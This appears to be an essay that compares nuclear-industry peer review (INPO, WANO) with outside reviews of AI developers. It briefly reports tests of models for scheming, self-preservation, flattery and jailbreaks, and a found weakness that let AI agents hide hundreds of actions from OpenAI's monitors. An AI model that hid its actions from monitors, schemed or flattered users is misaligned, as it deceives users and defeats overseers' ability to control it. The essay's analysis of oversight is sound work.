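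Chief executives saw one another's grades, and those with weak plants had to explain their problems and plans to the rest at a compulsory meeting, Claims Journal reported in 2010. Michael Morris, who ran American Electric Power, said, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately." He also admitted he knew more about the company's two reactors than about some of its coal plants.

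If a chief executive does not respond, INPO can go to the company's board of directors and can eventually suspend the company's membership. It had to go to the board over the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania.

### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran Peach Bottom's two reactors in the 1980s. Much of this account comes from a letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's board in January 1988. The company's chief operating officer then sent the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

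In December 1984 INPO's reviewers found that the plant's performance was declining. They told Austin and the chief executive, James Everett, that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work. Many of the problems had appeared in earlier evaluations.

INPO came back in December 1985, sooner than usual, and gave the plant a 5. The team recorded 431 shortfalls, 141 of them involving staff performance, according to the *Peach Bottom chronology* compiled by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. Pate told Everett that standards were "unacceptably low" and found the company's managers defensive. In April 1986, after operators had mishandled the reactor's control rods, Pate met both executives privately.

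The NRC was worried too. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors, and that November the NRC's chairman spoke to Everett in person about the plant's performance.

INPO's reviewers saw some improvement in October 1986 and raised the grade to 4. Late that year the company hired six engineers from General Electric and assigned them to the shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers reported what they saw to the company's managers and, when that did not work, to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty.

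Witnesses later told the company's investigators that everyone in the control room had been asleep on one occasion, and that operators had played video games and fought with rubber bands and balls of paper. The company at first refused to show INPO this material, and Pate had to insist.

The company removed operators and managers at the plant, but apparently nobody at head office lost their job. In September 1987 its executives told the NRC's commissioners that the causes lay mainly at the plant, although INPO had told them otherwise. The NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, rebuked them in what a spokesman called the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard from Zech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). Austin told an adviser that the company had expected roughly that reaction. INPO's next evaluation returned the plant to a rating of 5.

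Pate had briefed a committee of the board in August, and he went further in his letter of January 1988. He blamed a defensive culture that began at the top, and predicted that the company's planned reorganisation would fail because the same managers would still be in charge. He asked the company to send copies to its insurer (NEIL), the plant's co-owners and its regulator (the NRC), so that they would all know what INPO thought.

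Everett and Austin left within months, and the company brought in new leaders from outside. The NRC also required substantial changes at every level of the company before it would allow a restart, as Zech explained in 1988. The first reactor restarted in 1989.

INPO deserves credit for seeing the decline more than two years before the shutdown. But two years of private warnings did not fix the plant, and INPO raised the plant's grade a few months before the NRC closed it. The reviewers may never have seen the worst behaviour, because operators were unlikely to fall asleep in front of a visiting team. The NRC learned of it from engineers working ordinary shifts.

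INPO got what it wanted only after the NRC had closed the plant and Pate had gone to the board. Rees concludes that utilities across the industry listened to INPO partly because they knew the NRC could take harsher action.

### Whether INPO made plants safer

American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island. By 2010 they had run more than 90 per cent of the time for three years, according to Claims Journal. In its chapter of the NRC report, INPO puts the median plant above 93 per cent, on a slightly different measure, and says that workers' radiation doses and industrial accidents are near record lows. But emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years, and the industry is struggling to meet its target of halving the number of serious equipment and operating problems.

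Running time is an indirect measure of safety. A plant can run with few shutdowns because its equipment is reliable and its staff are careful, or because its managers put off inspections.

It is also hard to tell how much INPO contributed to the improvement. Every American nuclear utility joined, so researchers have no similar plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC tightened its rules and inspections in the same years, operators gained experience, and some weak plants closed. Devanney, who thinks INPO did far more for safety than the NRC, still attributes much of the increase in running time during the 1980s to growing demand for electricity.

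Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that selling reactors into competitive markets and grouping them under fewer owners also raised their operating performance by about 10 per cent. INPO reviewed both groups of plants in that comparison, so its reviews cannot explain the difference.

*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) mentions a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effect. The researchers credited INPO with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. That is plausible, but any such model has to assume how the plants would have done without INPO, because none of them went without it.

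The benefit of sharing lessons is easier to see. About 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, much as one later did at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse shift supervisor worked out what was happening and prevented damage to the reactor. Nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island, who could have stopped the accident by closing one valve. INPO's event reports now make a failure of this kind much less likely.

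### Davis-Besse and Fukushima

Davis-Besse came close to a serious accident again in 2002, when workers found that boric acid had corroded a hole in the reactor's lid. The hole was roughly the size of a football and about six inches deep, and only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the reactor's cooling water.

There had been signs for years. Rust-coloured deposits had built up on the lid, and airborne particles clogged the filters of radiation monitors so quickly that staff replaced them every day or two. Each department dealt with its own problem separately. INPO's reviewers did not connect these signs either, although a review team that compares notes every evening should be good at doing so.

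The NRC didn't either. Its staff had considered ordering the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but agreed to let it run until February 2002, relying partly on the company's inaccurate account of earlier inspections. If INPO relied on the same records, the two kinds of oversight were not independent, and one inaccurate source could cause both to fail.

In 2003 INPO began sending specialists to look for leaks and corrosion in the cooling systems of this type of reactor. This was sensible, because a general review team has about two weeks to look at everything from fire drills to leadership, and may not include anyone who knows how boric acid corrodes steel.

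Fukushima exposed a different gap. Before 2011, WANO's reviewers concentrated on how well people ran a plant and largely took its design for granted. Fukushima Daiichi's owner had designed its defences for a tsunami of about 6 metres. The owner's engineers calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company had not built higher defences when a wave about 14 metres high struck in 2011.

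A review team could have watched the operators for two weeks, found their work excellent, and never asked about the sea wall. Ellis's lessons from the accident include long power cuts, flooding, the cooling of used fuel and emergency planning. Good everyday work does little to prevent most of these problems. WANO has since added design and emergency preparedness to its reviews, and now visits plants every four years instead of every six. Reviewers of an AI developer could make the same mistake if they checked whether staff followed the company's safety plan but not whether the plan covered the right dangers.

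### Reactor start-ups

The utilities that founded INPO had just been through the Three Mile Island accident together. Many of the companies now designing reactors did not exist then, and most have never built a reactor. Camacho reported in April 2026 that several were reluctant to join INPO. Of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, only Natura Resources belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

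The companies gave various reasons. Oklo said it hoped to join the supplier programme as early as this year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said that INPO's model might not suit small reactors, and that Aalo first wanted to know how the NRC would oversee them. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said more bluntly that businesses question any cost that does not directly help them make money, and that newcomers have not yet seen INPO improve their reliability. Devanney suspects that the problem lies partly with INPO, because the big utilities control it and have little reason to welcome competitors.

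Their absence would matter more now than it would have a few years ago. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that INPO's reviews are far more intrusive than anything the NRC does. Nieh has also defended plans for fewer government inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. This argument may justify fewer inspections of the utilities that INPO has reviewed for decades, but not of a start-up that INPO has never visited.

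On 21 July TerraPower announced that INPO had accepted it as an operating member, the first developer of advanced reactors to join. Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) reports that the company is building a 345-megawatt plant in Wyoming and plans to apply for an operating licence by March 2028. This is encouraging for INPO, but TerraPower already belonged to the supplier programme, so we can infer little from its decision about the companies that have stayed away from INPO. Some of these companies may join once they need insurance, since insurers refer to INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

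### Offshore oil

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started the worst offshore oil spill in American history. President Obama appointed a commission to investigate, and INPO officials spoke at one of its meetings that August. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, told reporters that it might recommend a body like INPO for oil companies, in addition to strong federal regulation.

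The commission argued in its final report, *Deep Water* (2011), that government inspectors would struggle to keep up with drilling technology, whereas experts from the industry could judge it and push companies beyond the legal minimum. Oil companies also had a common interest in safety. After the spill, the government suspended deepwater drilling even for companies that had nothing to do with the accident.

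The commission also saw why the INPO model might not transfer to the oil industry. Oil companies compete with one another and guard their methods. Their wells and equipment vary much more than reactors do, and close cooperation could raise problems under competition law. Ellis draws the same contrast, noting that nuclear utilities mostly served separate regions, used nearly identical technology and had few trade secrets to protect.

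The commission thought these obstacles were manageable, but it wanted the new body separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association. API both wrote technical standards and lobbied for the industry, which the commission thought had weakened the standards. INPO, by contrast, does not lobby or promote nuclear power, because doing so could damage its credibility.

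In 2011 the industry created the Center for Offshore Safety, but set it up within API. The centre collects safety data from its members, shares lessons and accredits the outside firms that audit companies' safety management. Federal rules require offshore operators to undergo these audits, so the centre does have regulatory backing.

This work is useful, but closer to auditing than to peer review. The centre does not give companies grades that their chief executives must defend in front of rivals, and it has no counterpart to NEIL. It is hard to tell whether the centre has made another Deepwater Horizon less likely, because such accidents are so rare.

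### Chemicals

The chemical industry provides better evidence, because researchers could compare companies in its safety programme with the many that stayed outside. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies in Canada responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental principles. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and required all its members to sign up. But for many years members largely assessed themselves, and the association did not expel those that fell short.

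In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions that American plants must report by law, and weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was. Their sample covered about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Members improved no faster than non-members, and on some measures more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that without penalties, a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little to improve.

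Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed the industry until 2001 and found that members' plants polluted about 16 per cent more than similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion study, they found that membership cut the number of industrial accidents by roughly two-thirds. One possible explanation is that a voluntary programme works best where companies already have a strong reason to avoid the harm. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and makes the news, while routine pollution mostly harms other people.

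In the 2000s the American association began to require certification by outside auditors. Some of the best evidence on whether such checks help comes from ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that also uses outside auditors. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American plants that were major sources of air pollution. Certified plants cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers accounted for each plant's past emissions and record of obeying the law.

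Companies choose whether to seek certification, so those that do may already care more. Auditors check whether a company has a system for managing pollution, not whether it pollutes less. Still, the results suggest that outside checks can help even when the penalties for failing them are mild.

Researchers could test these programmes only because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions. Researchers have no such figures for INPO's grades, and a peer-review scheme for AI would be equally hard to judge unless developers had to publish comparable safety data from the start.

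## Outside reviews of AI developers today

Several groups already review AI developers from outside, but what they can learn depends on what the companies let them see. Some read only published documents, some test the models, and a few now work inside the companies. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

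### Reading what companies publish

A safety framework is a company's published policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It explained each of the 780 scores with quotations and suggested improvements, so a company can see why it lost marks. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

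The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best company's practice on each criterion. This "peer ceiling" is 51 per cent across all 65 criteria. For example, if one company scores 60 per cent on one criterion and zero on another, and a rival does the reverse, each averages 30 per cent. A company that copied the better practice on each would score 60 per cent.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
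|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

Governance should be the easiest area to improve, because most of the commitments have already been made by at least one company. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Companies could not improve much in risk analysis by copying one another. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" without saying how they would measure severity.

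The frameworks also leave companies a lot of freedom by using phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. California law may encourage this, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives the developer a good reason to keep its promises vague.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas. It used public information up to 3 June 2026 and survey answers from five of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

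| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
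| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers plans for controlling future AI that could match or exceed human abilities, and it was the weakest area across the industry.

OpenAI came first in risk assessment, narrowly ahead of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The index appeared in July, the same month as the Hugging Face break-in. The first warning signs dated from May, when the institute was still collecting evidence, but the reviewers could not have known about them because OpenAI had not published them. A reader who took the grade as a sign that OpenAI had its testing under control would have been badly misled.

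The index also partly measures whether companies agree and cooperate with the institute. Its indicators include whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe, and whether it completed the institute's survey. A careful company could decline either. The grades for safety frameworks also use criteria and evidence from SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and colleagues did their study. Anthropic's first place in both reviews is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

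Companies can fairly object that reviews like these give them no credit for work they have not published. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor safety from poor transparency. For example, it could not assess how much companies spend protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this. Some of that secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief.

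The same limitation can also make a company look better than it is. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the company kept it, so a company could score well on promises it ignored. A company that thinks its unpublished work deserves credit can let an outsider examine that work.

### Testing a rival's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. This is the closest AI developers have come to reviewing one another.

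Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, willingness to help with dangerous requests, self-preservation and the ability to undermine safety tests. According to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did about as well as Anthropic's models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 caused concern. Most of the models flattered users to some degree, but o3 did not. OpenAI tested whether Anthropic's Claude models followed the right instructions when given conflicting ones, and whether they resisted jailbreaks, made things up or schemed. The models handled conflicting instructions well. They often refused to answer when they might have been wrong, which prevents mistakes but makes a model less useful.

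A rival's tests are valuable because a developer's own tests may share its blind spots. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic said that no single team could explore every useful scenario. VentureBeat also reported that, in the tests, o3 was better aligned than a Claude model, meaning it behaved more as its developers intended. The companies were at least willing to publish results that were unfavorable to one of them.

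But the exercise covered only models that the public could already use. Anthropic did not test GPT-5, which OpenAI launched before the results came out. The companies ran the tests in simulated settings and did not examine each other's training runs, security, internal use of AI or release decisions. This kind of exercise could not have uncovered the weaknesses behind the Hugging Face break-in, which mostly involved an unreleased model in an internal test.

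The two companies were not on especially good terms either. The month they published their results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Anthropic's tools over a possible breach of the terms of use.

Specialist organisations, rather than rival developers, do most outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sorts this work into three functions: "confirmation" checks the developer's own tests, "robustness" applies different methods to see whether the conclusions hold, and "supplementation" provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The cross-testing in 2025 fell mainly under robustness.

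Suppose a developer concludes that its model could not help an amateur make a biological weapon. To confirm this, an outsider could rerun the developer's tests and check that the questions measure the hard parts of making a weapon rather than general knowledge of biology. Another outsider could test the conclusion's robustness by designing new tests or looking for ways around the model's safeguards. A biosecurity specialist who helped the developer write the original questions would be providing supplementation, which may improve safety but does not give the public an independent check.

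The Forum represents the developers and lets them decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them. It recommends that assessors get only the minimum information they need. It also acknowledges that outside assessment lacks settled technical standards and has few qualified assessors. It adds that a reviewer who reads only documents learns how safeguards are supposed to work but may miss how they perform under stress.

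### Reviewers inside the companies

In early 2026 METR tried a deeper review of four rival developers at once. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR's researchers access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. A team that reviews several companies can notice weaknesses they share, which is a large part of INPO's value.

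METR and Redwood Research each then sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site and kept their laptops on the premises. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. Public documents would not have revealed this. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers have not checked the fixes.

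OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had redacted, so readers could not tell how much was missing.

A dispute over the terms began after Amodei and Altman promised employee-like access in September. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

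#### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work with company laptops, desks and access to internal systems. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Withholding the design protects valuable secrets, but it could also hide a safety problem, such as a new design that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

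Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. This is an improvement on the summer review at OpenAI, because readers can at least learn that the evaluators think a redaction went too far.

METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

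*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR largely meets this standard. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free use of their models.

Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic announced. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. With that much at stake, it has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, though this doesn't mean its evaluators will be dishonest. Anthropic says that nobody has settled how to fund independent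 evaluation.

#### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own task. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the organisations can see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved at different stages of training.

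| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, who may speak freely only to staff OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One training run; the scope of a second assessment is not yet agreed |
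| Transluce | Review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to find and fix problems during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Apollo's task is the closest to an audit. Apollo will check four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that tough tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted subversion inside OpenAI, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Goodfire's work looks more like the Forum's third function, supplementation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it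 down.

Apollo can publish what it learns from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that a team ignored a serious alert for a week. If Apollo finds the alert in the logs, it can report the delay. If it doesn't, and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can only say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

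A rule like this protects a company from gossip, and INPO's reviewers also check their facts with the plant. The limits on who may talk to the assessors are harder to defend. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the two can talk substantively. At Peach Bottom, engineers who got nowhere with the company's managers went to the NRC. An OpenAI engineer in that position could not tell Apollo much until OpenAI was involved. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration, which may make others more cautious.

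In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

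The critics are right that the assessors' access is not what Altman promised, but it is far more than outsiders had a few months earlier. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI, or 18 person-days. Apollo's six people will spend roughly 500 person-days there on a much narrower question than a WANO team, which has about 20 people and spends around 200 person-days examining an entire nuclear plant. None of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

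### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this work was separate from the new embedded team and had begun well before that arrangement. The work still gives the best idea so far of what deep access can achieve.

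The larger report was about whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

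METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of this number. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR was more confident that faster growth in Anthropic's computing power did not explain the acceleration.

The evidence varied in quality. Benchmark scores implied an acceleration of 1.9 times, but benchmarks over-represent tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, because the employees had put little effort into them and because making individuals 12 times as productive does not make a whole company 12 times faster.

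The second report compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." A review of public documents alone could not have found this, because it would have relied on Anthropic's own account. METR had also reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated version, and expected Anthropic to change the public report in line with the update.

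Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. These experienced outsiders evidently learned something from the access that they could not have worked out from released models.

But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than it would like. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster.

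This argument deserves more sympathy than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets. A nuclear plant that shares a better way to maintain its generators makes every plant safer, but an AI company that reveals how it sped up its research may help its rivals speed up too, which could increase the danger METR was investigating. However, Anthropic decides what is too dangerous to publish, and it would also lose money if its methods leaked. If a second group of experts could read the unredacted report and say whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions, the public would not have to rely on METR and Anthropic alone.

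### A design for full audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more thorough system. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security and wider social effects such as addiction to chatbots. Some of the paper's roughly 45 contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce. These organisations would gain work from such a system, but their staff also know from experience what evaluators lack.

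The proposal requires audits to cover the whole company because a model might pass every test and still be dangerous if staff run it internally with weak monitoring or managers can overrule the safety team. Auditors would examine computing hardware, internal use of AI and how the company makes decisions, in addition to the models.

Not every audit can justify the same confidence, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

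| Level | What the audit involves | Use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, which relies heavily on information from the company and mostly concerns particular systems | Starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take fewer of the company's claims for granted and examine more of its systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
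| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

These levels grade the audit, not the company. A developer could get a bad result from an AAL-2 audit, or a good result from an AAL-1 audit that missed something important. If companies advertised the level as a mark of safety, people would probably misread it, as some have misread INES ratings.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic appears close to AAL-2, because it combines broad access with freedom to examine the company's practices. OpenAI's four assessments examine some areas in depth but together do not cover the whole company. Neither approach would reliably catch a company that set out to mislead its reviewers. This matters even in a mature industry such as nuclear power, where the owner of the Davis-Besse plant gave an inaccurate account of its inspections.

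The Frontier Model Forum favours giving auditors the minimum necessary access, while Brundage and colleagues want them to examine the inner workings of models, training processes and records of decisions, and to interview staff. To protect secrets, they suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, and the company's board and sometimes regulators would get the full one.

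Audits would also expire, because a developer may replace its best model within months, whereas a reactor changes slowly enough for WANO to visit a plant every four years. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds. If an auditor approved a model's safeguards assuming it had no internet access, the approval would lapse as soon as the company connected it. Auditors would review matters that change more slowly, such as safety culture, at regular intervals, and investigate again after a major release or a serious incident.

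To keep auditors independent, the proposal calls for them to disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It does not settle who should pay for the audits. An auditor whose income comes from the developer has a reason to please it, and philanthropic funding may not cover regular audits of every frontier developer.

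### How these reviews compare with INPO's

None of the reviewers now inside AI companies comes from a rival developer. The companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors, and Reuters reported that one measure under discussion would stop people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. INPO, by contrast, relies on reviewers to carry lessons from one plant to another. If AI companies restrict each evaluator to one developer, they will protect their secrets but lose much of the benefit of peer review.

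The AI reviews also carry much less force than INPO's. An embedded evaluator at an AI company can publish a worrying report, but the terms announced so far do not specify what the company must do in response. One advantage of the AI reviews over INPO's is that the public can read at least part of most of them.

| Review | Reviewers | Access | Scope | Publication | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
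| INPO review | INPO staff and experts from other operators | Work on site, interviews and records | Whole plant, including its management and culture | Private, though the utilities' insurer can see the report | Corrective action, follow-up and a grade that can affect insurance |
| Scores for 12 safety frameworks | Researchers at a non-profit | Published frameworks | Written commitments | Public | Publicity |
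| AI Safety Index | Seven outside experts | Public documents and a survey | Nine companies' safety practices | Public, except individual reviewers' grades | Publicity |
| OpenAI–Anthropic tests | Each company's researchers | Released models | Behaviour in simulated settings | Public | None set |
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR employees | Close to an employee's, with some exclusions | Risks, incidents and company practices | METR decides, subject to narrow redactions | None set |
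| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Four outside organisations | Agreed materials and limited contact with staff | A specific task for each | Assessors' own reports, subject to redactions and other limits | None set |
| Proposed frontier AI audit | Independent auditors | Deep access that varies by assurance level | Whole company | Public summary, with a full report for the board | A formal finding that insurers and government buyers could use |

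## How AI companies' culture and incentives differ

INPO fills its review teams with people from other operators, while AI developers keep their rivals' staff out, mainly because of competition. When INPO began, most utilities did not compete with one another, so a manager could explain a better way to test a pump without helping a competitor. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, and many of their methods are trade secrets.

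### Competition and secrecy

Competition already affects safety promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger limit. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, sees a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure will release products they haven't tested enough, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

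INPO's history suggests that competition makes peer review harder but not impossible. Many American reactors now sell power in competitive markets, and INPO still reviews them. But the utilities had learned to trust INPO before those markets opened, and learning about another plant's maintenance rarely helps a plant win customers. AI developers compete on the quality of their models and the speed of their research, and a reviewer with deep access would see both.

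Much of what peer reviewers need to know would be of little help to a rival building a better model, such as whether staff investigated an alert, whether monitoring covers every group of machines, and whether the last incident led to any changes. Reviewers from rival companies could cover only these less sensitive matters and leave training methods to evaluators with no ties to a competitor. This division would fail only where a secret method was itself the safety problem.

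*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also points out that companies spend too little on safety research because rivals can copy the results for free. Peer review would spread good ideas faster, but it could also give each company less reason to fund new ones.

### Reviewers who may soon work for a competitor

In the Los Angeles Times, Victor doubted that many AI companies would lend out key employees or let their intellectual property leak. California law adds to this risk because it voids non-compete clauses, so an engineer could review a rival in March and join another competitor in June. A confidentiality agreement would still apply, but the engineer would remember which of the rival's experiments failed.

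But the same freedom to change employers also weakens the objection. Engineers already take what they know with them when they move, so a two-week review of how a company handles incidents would add fairly little to what already leaks. Victor also thinks enough leading engineers worry about AI to staff a review body, provided it pays them well. They would resemble INPO's permanent staff more than its borrowed experts, and they would need regular periods of practical work because their knowledge would quickly become outdated.

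### Standards that keep changing

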